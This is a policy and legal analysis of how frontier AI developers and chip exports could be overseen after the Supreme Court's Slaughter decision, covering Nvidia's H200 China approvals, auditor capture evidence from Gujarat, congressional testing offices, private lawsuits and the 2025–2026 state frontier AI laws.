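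By May 2026 the department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The House Foreign Affairs Committee later disclosed that the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips in six months, some for companies the Pentagon lists as backed by the Chinese military. Approval did not guarantee delivery, because Beijing was holding back imports to help its own chip makers. In November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

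Some of Nvidia's influence on these decisions is documented, at least in testimony. Huang said on a podcast that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had phoned him early in the administration, called him a "national treasure" and offered him direct access to the President (Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid China Chip Scandal* retells the story). On December 2, 2026, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told four lawmakers that the department had sent Nvidia its proposed conditions for the H200 sales early that year (The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, 2026, draws on the committee's summary of his testimony). He said Nvidia showed the conditions to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies, which suggested edits. Teter then presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with American agencies, at the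 request of Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of BIS. Nobody has established whether the department adopted any of the edits.

According to the same summary, Kessler also let Teter speak to the officials investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips. American authorities suspect Megaspeed of smuggling some of them to China; it denies wrongdoing. The investigators told Teter that sharing information about an open case would be "highly unusual". *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority, adds that Teter had questions about Huang's motives in the matter. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) notes that most of the wider story comes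 from unnamed officials, that no charges are public, and that the department says it acted "strictly by the book".

Other claims about Nvidia's influence rest only on the order of events. The GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers of advanced chips first. *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, an opinion article in The Business Times, says the Act disappeared from the annual defence bill in late 2025 after Huang met Trump, and that the H200 approval came within weeks. Representative Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, has pointed to a $25 million gift that Nvidia reportedly made towards the White House ballroom some months before the approval. Neither sequence proves that Nvidia caused the approval.

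The administration also had a policy argument. Huang maintains that shutting Nvidia out of China gives Huawei, its main Chinese rival, a protected market in which to improve. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026) reports that some officials agree with him, though it notes Nvidia's financial interest in a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion. Nvidia also did not get everything it wanted, since Trump never let it sell its more advanced Blackwell chips to China (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

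The politics changed abruptly in November 2026. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12 after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Four days later the administration tightened its rules on chip exports to several countries and on data centres abroad that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The next day Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the licensed chips to China, but did not explain why. Huang returned as chief executive after 11 days, according to *The Jensen Huang and Nvidia controversy* (Betz, 2026).

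If Congress had given these licences to a protected commission, Huang would have had to persuade three commissioners instead of one President, and Trump could not have exchanged approvals for a share of the revenue. But the commission would still have needed Nvidia's technical knowledge to write workable conditions, and Nvidia could still have lobbied Congress against the GAIN AI Act. The commission would also have relied on the companies' own checks. According to *Nvidia's top lawyer contradicts CEO Huang in interview, US lawmakers say* (2026), Meeks said after the two interviews that Nvidia "had no real person in charge" of export compliance. In October a Chinese university on an American export blacklist had managed to buy H200s, Reuters reported.

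Congress may now take some of these decisions itself. Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Resigns After Spy Affair Reports, Lawmakers Push China Chip Curbs* reports that the Senate's defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress block chip licences much as it can block arms sales, and the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for advanced chips. The arms-sales model is weak because the President can veto a resolution against a sale, and Congress has never stopped a sale with one. The Overwatch Act would also give chip companies another reason to lobby the committees.

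### Do commissions or Presidents resist companies better?

Forty consumer, privacy and open markets groups made the argument for commissions in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025), which supported Rebecca Slaughter in the Supreme Court. They argue that an official who can lose her job at any time has to worry about every company with access to the President, while a protected, bipartisan commission can make an unpopular decision and defend it.

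Justice Kagan made the best-known argument for presidential control in her 2001 article, *Presidential Administration*. She argued that because the whole country elects the President, he has more reason than an agency to consider the general public instead of a narrow group. Few voters know who sits on a commission, but the industry it regulates follows its decisions closely.

The consumer groups' best example is tobacco. In January 1964 the Surgeon General reported that smoking was dangerous, and the FTC quickly proposed to require warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. The White House asked the commission to drop the rule. President Johnson was close to a powerful tobacco lobbyist, but he could not lawfully fire the commissioners over the rule, and they adopted it. The companies had more success in Congress, which in 1965 required a milder warning on packets and none in advertisements.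 The FTC kept reporting to Congress on cigarette advertising, and a few years later Congress banned it from radio and television. Removal protection probably helped the commission resist Johnson, but it could not stop Congress from weakening the rule.

Air travel is a better example for Kagan's side. The Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent commission with removal protection, decided which airlines could fly which routes and what they could charge. Between 1950 and 1974 it granted none of the 79 applications it received from companies that wanted to start scheduled domestic service. Presidents Ford and Carter both pushed for competition. Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn as chair, Kahn began opening routes, and Congress abolished most of the controls in 1978. However, Carter changed the board by filling vacancies, which the old law allowed, and did not have to fire anyone.

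The history of the Consumer Product Safety Commission offers evidence for both sides. The consumer groups credit its independence for the national ban on lead paint in 1978, while Barkow calls the agency vivid proof of the limits of the usual protections. Its staff fell from almost 1,000 in 1980 to about 400 in 2007. That year, after recalls of millions of toys, some coated with lead paint, its acting chair opposed parts of a Senate bill that would have strengthened the agency. Procedures that Congress designed to help consumers also helped manufacturers, who could afford to use them.

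Agencies under the President's control have failed badly too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing do part of the safety certification of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. A House committee blamed "grossly insufficient oversight", which it attributed to regulatory capture. The 40 consumer, privacy and open markets groups contrast the FAA with the independent National Transportation Safety Board, which recommended smoke detectors in airliners nearly ten years before the FAA required them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the board only makes recommendations and is not accountable for their cost.

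The Minerals Management Service, in the Interior Department, both collected royalties from offshore oil wells and policed their safety, until an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers in 2010. The tariff on H200 chips gives the government a similar stake in sales it is supposed to restrict for security reasons. If the tariff had applied to the full $2.4 billion in chips Nvidia sold to China in one quarter, it would have raised $600 million.

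Advocates and critics chose these cases, so they cannot show which kind of agency fails more often. They do suggest that a President's national constituency helps when many voters notice the problem. Millions of passengers could see that fares were too high, so Ford and Carter could hope for credit if fares fell. Hardly any voters follow chip licences, so a President could expect little credit for refusing one. If a few AI developers become the national champions that Wilf-Townsend describes, a President would have more reason to protect them than to resist them.

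### Rules against capture

Barkow proposes "equalizing factors", design features that help an agency resist one-sided pressure whether or not the President can fire its leaders. *Slaughter* struck down none of these features, which cover the agency's funding, the people it hires, its relations with other federal agencies and the states, and its ability to publish information and win political allies.

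Metzger (2011), in *Designing Agency Independence*, saw the 2010 financial reform law, which created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, as an unusual chance to test such ideas. The results so far are mixed. The bureau's separate funding kept hostile members of Congress from cutting its budget but did not stop its acting director from declining the money in 2025.

An AI commission could raise its money from the industry, but some fees would leave it more open to industry pressure than others. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and a bank that disliked it could switch to another regulator. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, switched to the office in 2007, shortly before the housing crash nearly ruined the company. Congress closed the office in 2011. A yearly charge on every large data centre would be safer, as long as no company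 could avoid it by choosing a more lenient agency.

Federal law already bars senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year after they leave, but they can usually go straight to work for a company they regulated. Congress could bar commissioners and senior inspectors from working for a licensed developer or chip maker for, say, two years after they leave. Extending the ban to every junior engineer would be harder to justify, since SEC lawyers who later took jobs on the industry side had not been lenient with industry while at the agency. It would also make hiring harder, and Wilf-Townsend points out that civil service pay already makes it harder for agencies to compete for scarce AI experts. Congress has let the SEC and several other financial regulators pay more than the normal scale, and it could let the commission do the same.

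Better pay would also help with the information problem. A commission with its own engineers and computing power could test a model or a chip itself instead of accepting the company's results. It would still need access to the product, so Congress would have to set penalties for companies that refuse the commission's requests for data.

A public advocate could speak for people who have no lobbyist. Most states have an official who represents households when an electricity company asks to raise its prices. An AI advocate could see the confidential evidence in a licence case, question the company's experts and publish objections. The President could probably fire a federal advocate, but the objections would remain on the record, where a court could consider them.

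Disclosure is the least burdensome of these measures. Congress could require the commission to publish each draft rule it sends to a company, along with the company's comments and a note of every meeting. This requirement would have revealed the Chinese companies' edits to the public in early 2026 instead of December. The commission could still withhold trade secrets and security details.

These rules restrict only commissioners and staff. Since *Slaughter*, a company that cannot persuade a commissioner may still persuade the President to replace her. A two-year employment ban would not have stopped Huang from phoning the White House. To cover such calls, Congress would have to extend the disclosure rule to the President's aides, who might claim that their conversations are confidential.

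Barkow also leaves open what to do about an agency that an industry has already captured. Congress could redesign it, but *Agency Hygiene* (2010), a reply by the law professor Nicholas Bagley, warns that this could take a very long time. Bagley suggests a body within the executive branch that would look for capture and recommend reforms, along with rules that push Congress to act on them. He also considers requiring the executive branch to carry out the recommendations unless Congress formally objects.

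*Slaughter* does not prevent Congress from creating such a body, but the President could probably dismiss its leaders if they investigated a company he favoured. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who look for waste and misconduct inside federal agencies. Congress could reduce the damage by requiring the body to send its findings to Congress as soon as they were complete, so that the President could not suppress them by dismissing its leaders later.

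## Could independent oversight sit outside the federal executive branch?

The President can dismiss people who carry out federal law, but not the staff of a private testing company, an office director whom Congress appoints, or a state attorney general. Any of them could do part of a frontier AI commission's work, but none could use all the tools of compute oversight. The table gives the likely limits, assuming Congress or a state passed the necessary law.

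| Tool | Private body | Office of Congress | State agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Can check companies' reports | Can receive reports and publish totals | Can require reports from companies that do business in the state |
| Chip registry | Can keep the records | Can keep the records | Can cover chips inside the state |
| Licences | Can supply test results only | Can supply test results only | Possible for models offered in the state |
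| Inspections | Only where a law or contract gives access | Mostly documents, by subpoena | Possible for data centres inside the state |
| Customer checks | Can audit a cloud provider's checks | Can study them | Risky where they affect foreign trade |
| Penalties | None without government review | None | Yes |

### Private testers and auditors

An independent verification organization (IVO) is an accredited private body that tests AI systems or audits developers against public standards. Wilf-Townsend describes several versions. The auditors might verify a company's own safety claims or check whether it follows government rules. Audits might be compulsory, or companies might volunteer for them in return for limits on their liability. The auditors could receive public funding or compete for clients in what the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark call a "regulatory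 market".

The usual arguments for this model are that a private body can pay market salaries and can change a test without spending years on a new rule. Since *Slaughter*, Wilf-Townsend has added the argument that it would be better insulated from political pressure. A President can direct an agency every day, but could influence an auditor mainly when its licence or contract came up for review. A long contract that officials could end only through a formal process would reduce that influence further. Wilf-Townsend expects only partial insulation, does not want complete independence, and would leave national security reviews with the executive branch.

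Andrew Freedman goes further in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*. He argues that commissioners were never truly independent, since defying a President carried risks long before anyone was fired. He proposes separating the measurement of what AI systems can do from the political decision about how to respond. Competing IVOs would run the tests and report to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, which would validate their methods. Elected and accountable institutions would decide how safe the systems must be. No single office could suppress the findings, because Congress, the states and the public could all act on them.

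Freedman has a stake in the idea because he leads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes IVOs. The California Senate Rules Committee's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), lists Fathom as the group that proposed the state's bill on IVOs.

Freedman's plan also leaves the President more influence than it first appears to. CAISI's leaders answer to the Commerce Secretary. Freedman writes that an IVO would lose its accreditation if it lost its independence, but the President could probably fire the official who decides whether that has happened. An administration that disliked a tester's results could withdraw the tester's accreditation or rewrite the standards it works to. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states accredit testers as well.

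Competition may also make testing less accurate, because if developers choose their own testers, they may prefer those who find the fewest risks. Freedman instead expects the testers who are best at finding risks to win the work. But Wilf-Townsend points out that credit rating agencies contributed to the 2008 financial crisis, and warns of "safetywashing", in which a weak auditor's approval makes a developer look safer than it is.

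### The audit experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year and reports the plant's emissions to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, but the rules were otherwise strict on paper. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit one plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

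Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these incentives for some plants and not others. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half at random and made four changes for that group:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
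2. The auditor's fee came from a common pool and was fixed in advance at 45,000 rupees (about $900). Other plants paid about 24,000 on average, often less than honest measurement would have cost.
3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

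To measure how truthful ordinary audits were, the researchers sent the same engineers to a sample of plants in the unchanged group. For dust and soot from boilers, auditors had reported 93 per cent of those plants as within the legal limit, but the engineers found 59 per cent above it. Auditors had reported nearly three-quarters of the readings as just under the limit, when only a fifth were actually in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal.

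The four changes cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time and reported more honestly on the plants the researchers had assigned them, so the result did not come from recruiting better auditors. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, the common pool and the repeat visits together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Some false reporting continued, and they caution that the result may not carry over to other industries.

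Auditors would be more tempted to please AI developers than to please factories in Gujarat, because there are only a few frontier developers and an auditor who lost one client might lose a large part of its income. Chemists agree on how to measure soot, but two honest testers may disagree about whether a model could help someone build a weapon, so a regulator could not easily dock the pay of whichever tester was "wrong". Counting the chips in a data centre or the operations in a training run is closer to measuring soot, so the Gujarat design would suit compute oversight better than judgments about dangerous capabilities.

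### How much power a private body may hold

Congress cannot simply give the commission's powers to a private tester. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, private parties may help the government regulate but may not regulate others on their own authority. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set wages and hours for everyone else. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), it upheld a revised coal law under which industry boards proposed prices and a public commission made the final decision.

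The Court took the same approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned charges on telephone companies. A private company calculates the figures behind the charges, and the challengers called this an unlawful delegation. Six Justices disagreed, because the company only advises and the Federal Communications Commission decides.

Recent disputes have concerned self-regulatory organisations, private bodies that police an industry under an agency's supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees stockbrokers in this way, under the SEC. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because expulsion would put the firm out of business at once. The court let the rest of FINRA's case against the firm go ahead.

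Courts have split over the private authority that Congress set up in 2020 to write and enforce safety and anti-doping rules for horse racing under the FTC's supervision. The Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that the authority's enforcement powers were unconstitutional. The Sixth Circuit had already rejected a similar challenge, and the Eighth Circuit soon did the same. In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' decisions and told both courts to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*.

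Freedman argues that IVOs avoid this difficulty because they would only measure, as financial auditors do, and leave coercion to the government. That is right as long as a test result has no automatic effect. If a statute instead banned the release of any model that failed an IVO's test, a developer could object, much as Alpine did, that a private company had shut its product out of the market. Congress could answer the objection by letting the Commerce Secretary review each failure before the ban began, but the final decision would then belong to someone the President can fire.

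Congress also could not avoid *Slaughter* by creating one national testing body and letting federal officials choose most of its board. In *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), the Supreme Court treated Amtrak as part of the government for constitutional purposes, despite its statute, because Congress had created it for public ends and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. If an AI testing body met those conditions and also had executive power, *Slaughter* would apply to its leaders. Accrediting several existing organisations would be safer than chartering a new one.

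### What would make an administration act on a finding?

A commenter on Freedman's article asks what would make an administration honour a measurement it dislikes, citing the Commerce Department's order against Fable, which overrode the developer's own view of the risk. This is the hardest problem for Freedman's plan, because he relies on credibility that testers earn over time, and a President who wants a model on the market, or off it, can ignore a credible report.

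Congress can at least make an outside body's findings harder to ignore. When the National Transportation Safety Board sends the Secretary of Transportation a recommendation, the Secretary must answer in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. An AI statute could impose the same duty on the Commerce Secretary. It could also block a model's release starting 30 days after a failed test, unless the Secretary published an order allowing it. The delay would let the government review the finding before the block took effect, and the Secretary would have to sign any order overriding it.

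A published finding could also help in court. Under the *State Farm* ruling, judges may set aside a decision that contradicts the evidence before the agency, and the agency would find it hard to leave an accredited tester's report out of that evidence. But export decisions like the Fable order are exempt from most of this judicial review.

The Gujarat experiment shows how much audits depend on the government's response. The regulator already punished the worst polluters. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants at least once, so plants had reason to fear an honest audit. Duflo and colleagues did not study a regulator that would rather not know about violations.

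Freedman's better answer is that others could act on the finding. An insurer could raise its premiums, a bank could refuse to use the model, and a state could open an investigation. None of them needs the President's permission, though they would do little about a secret training run or a model that a company uses only internally.

### An office that works for Congress

Congress has had its own technical experts before. Its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) studied scientific questions for lawmakers from 1972 to 1995, and its Government Accountability Office (GAO) still audits federal programmes. A new congressional office could test AI models, study how much computing capacity exists and who owns it, and publish the results. It would only measure and report, and *Buckley*'s passage on informative powers leaves room for such a body.

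For an AI testing office, how the director is appointed and removed matters more than which branch the office formally belongs to. It should follow the model of the Congressional Budget Office. The leaders of the two chambers appoint that office's director, either chamber can remove the director by a vote, and the President has no role. The President does appoint the Librarian of Congress, and in May 2025 Trump fired Carla Hayden from that post even though the library mainly serves Congress.

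Under *Bowsher v. Synar*, the case about the Comptroller General's spending cuts, an oversight body that answered to Congress could not carry out the law. The President appoints the Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, but only Congress can remove him, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for reasons such as neglect of duty. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that an official will obey whoever can dismiss him. If Congress could dismiss the person carrying out a law, it would in effect be carrying out the law itself, which the Constitution forbids. Roberts starts from the same premise in *Slaughter* but uses it in the President's favour.

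So the office could not enforce anything. Congress could not fix this by giving up its power to remove the director, because a director who carried out the law would then have to answer to the President.

The office's main practical difficulty would be access, because it would have to rely on the subpoenas of congressional committees. Senate subpoenas have an advantage because a 1978 law lets the Senate ask a federal court to order a private party to comply, without going through the Attorney General. Even so, enforcement can take long enough for an AI developer to finish a training run and release the model. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee investigating sex trafficking subpoenaed the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website. He refused, the Senate sued, and in August 2016, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to comply.

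Subpoenas must also serve lawmaking, not enforcement, so a general request for every large developer's training records would be easier to defend than a search for one company's unreported training run. Records alone would not be enough to test a model, because the office would need to run it, perhaps with its safeguards switched off. It is unclear whether a court would treat model weights like other documents. If the office obtained the weights, it would have to protect some of the most valuable files in the world.

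A subpoena would not give a congressional office the right to enter a data centre. Even executive inspectors ordinarily need the owner's consent or a warrant to search business premises, as the Supreme Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), and a congressional office that used a warrant to check compliance with the law would be doing executive work. Contracts offer a better route. The GAO can already examine the records of many federal contractors, and Congress could require any developer selling AI to federal agencies to let the new office test its models and confirm the computing power behind them. A company that sold nothing to the government could still refuse.

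The office would be protected from the President, but Congress could still defund it. The Office of Technology Assessment had a governing board with equal numbers from each party, but it closed because a new majority in Congress stopped its funding in 1995. Congress could do the same to an office that published an unwelcome finding about a large employer's data centre.

### Lawsuits that need no commission

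Congress could let people harmed by violations enforce the law themselves. Block and Goldman (2025), in *Congress Must Stand Up to the Supreme Court's Attacks on Independent Agencies*, propose this as a response to the loss of independent regulators. Block once sat on the National Labor Relations Board, whose statute does not let workers bring their own cases.

Employment discrimination law lets workers sue on their own. Shortly after Trump removed two Democratic members of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 2025, the commission dropped all its cases on behalf of transgender workers, according to Block and Goldman. Those workers could still go to court. Workers with a complaint about union rights could have gone only to the National Labor Relations Board.

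An AI statute could work the same way. If criminals shut down a hospital's computers using a model whose developer had hidden the size of its training run, the hospital could sue the developer for its losses, and the judge could order the developer to hand over its training logs. The President could not stop the case by firing anyone. Congress could also let a developer sue a rival that skipped required safety work, since a company that spent $200 million on that work would have lost sales to the rival. False-advertising law already allows suits between competitors.

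Such suits mostly come after the damage. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people cannot claim damages in federal court for a risk that never materialised. Someone who lives near a power grid that an unsafe model might attack would probably have no case. If the attack did happen, the damages could exceed the developer's total assets.

Rewards for whistleblowers could bring cases earlier. Under the False Claims Act, a person who knows that a company has cheated the government can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15 and 30 per cent of the money recovered. An engineer who knew of an unreported training run would be well placed to sue under a similar AI law. However, such suits are now more open to constitutional challenge. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida held that these plaintiffs exercise executive power without a proper appointment, and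 defendants can also cite the broad account of executive power in *Slaughter*. The Justice Department can also ask a court to dismiss such a case over the whistleblower's objection.

### The state laws of 2025 and 2026

States can both set requirements for AI companies and punish those that refuse to comply, which private testers and congressional offices cannot. California and New York adopted safety laws for frontier developers in late 2025, and Illinois followed in 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as very similar, except that only Illinois requires outside audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

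Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois bill, SB 315, on July 6. Dougherty (2026) reported the signing that day in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, with her own photograph of the ceremony in Chicago, and DLA Piper gives the same date. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) instead gives July 7, and Wilf-Townsend, writing on July 31, put the signing in the week of July 31.

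The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same figure as in the Senate bills, and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2027, these developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a yearly statement of their owners and contacts and paying a share of the programme's costs. The state's emergency management agency cannot reject a filing on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is weaker than a licence.

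Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Every three months by default, large companies must also send the agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, including models the public never sees.

Starting in 2028, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has followed the act. The developer must publish the report with sensitive passages removed and send a copy to the state. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer picks the auditor, pays it, and decides whether to hire it again. The same basic arrangement failed in Gujarat, which, unlike the act, limited how many years one auditor could serve. The developer may also require auditors to read documents on its premises and take no notes.

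The audit is also narrow. The act requires a company to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework. An auditor must assess the company's internal controls and can report that it failed to follow the framework, but has no public standard for how much risk is too much.

Only the Illinois Attorney General can seek the main penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $3 million in about 80 minutes. The act gives private citizens no right to sue.

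California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, covers the auditors, or IVOs. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set, by January 2028, criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. Developers don't have to use an IVO. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an IVO may charge market-rate fees to the company it assesses, and if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that the system was audited is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

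Lawmakers removed two larger ideas from the bill before passing it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses a version that would have protected developers from lawsuits if a private body certified their systems. The January 2026 version would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the final law as a voluntary framework. Developers who undergo an audit now get some help in court and a better reputation.

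A companion law, AB 1405, addresses misconduct by auditors. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that California must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and that from then on only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case for prosecution. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so the prospect of a later job could still influence them, which is a concern among scholars of regulatory capture.

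New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027, according to WXXI News. Its duties to publish and report resemble those in the California and Illinois laws. Connecticut has chosen a pilot programme in which state-approved organisations assess AI systems. Freedman writes that Virginia has also passed a bill on independent verification.

### Why the President cannot fire a state regulator

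State officials hold office under state law. Article II makes the President responsible for federal executive power, which does not include enforcing an Illinois statute. Voters elect the attorneys general of Illinois, California and New York, so not even their governors can fire them at will. Other officials, such as the head of Illinois's emergency agency, do answer to a governor. With fifty states, a company's political allies would at least have more people to persuade.

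Congress could not use the states to avoid presidential control over a federal AI law. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court barred Congress from ordering local sheriffs to run background checks on gun buyers. One reason Justice Scalia gave was that Congress could otherwise bypass the President by having officials he does not control enforce federal law. Congress may invite states to help, and several federal consumer laws let state attorneys general sue. But if Congress left all enforcement of a federal AI licence to them, a developer would have a serious argument against the arrangement under both *Printz* and *Slaughter*.

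The President has other ways to put pressure on states. The December 2025 executive order that led to the FTC's AI policy statement also directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it put some states' federal broadband money at risk. The Daily Herald reported that, at the signing, Pritzker accused Congress and the President of failing to act because many are "captive to special interests". States can oversee AI independently only as long as federal law allows it.

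### Preemption, and the reach of state law

Federal law overrides state law when Congress says so, or when the two conflict. An executive order alone cannot override state law. Branch notes that the Supreme Court held in *Rice v. Santa Fe Elevator* (1947) that federal law displaces the states' traditional powers over health, safety and fraud only if that was Congress's "clear and manifest" purpose. The FTC Act also describes some of its remedies as additions to state remedies. Courts may therefore reject the FTC's attempt to override state AI laws under its existing statute.

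States could not reject a clear act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, but a federal licensing law would change the bargaining, because companies would ask for one national rule in return for accepting licensing. Illinois has prepared for a milder outcome than a ban on state laws. A developer may comply with its incident and audit rules by following a federal law that the state agency judges at least as strict, as long as that law also requires outside audits.

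A second limit is that states have less power to regulate activity outside their borders. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court allowed California to ban the sale of pork from pigs that farmers in other states had kept in cramped conditions. By the same reasoning, Illinois can set conditions for a model that people in Chicago use, wherever the developer trained it. Illinois would have a weaker case for regulating a model that a company trains and uses only in Texas. The risk might cross state lines, but Illinois would be regulating work done entirely in another state.

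States have firmer control over buildings. A state could require every large data centre within its borders to report its capacity, register its chips and admit inspectors. Many states give data centres tax breaks, and could make these duties a condition of receiving them. But Illinois regulators would lose track of a chip once its owner moved it to Indiana, and a company that disliked the inspections could build elsewhere.

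States have almost no power to regulate exports. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because Congress had given the President control over sanctions on that country. A state that tried to stop Nvidia from selling chips to China, or told cloud providers which foreign customers to refuse, would probably lose in court for similar reasons.

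States could extend their oversight by creating a joint commission through an interstate compact, which is a contract between states. The commission could keep one chip registry and inspect data centres in every member state, and the President could not remove its members. A compact that only pooled powers the states already have might not need the consent of Congress, but one that cut into federal power would. Congress normally gives consent by passing a law, which the President can veto. The commission would cover little of the country's compute unless states such as Virginia and Texas joined, and those states compete with each other for data centres.
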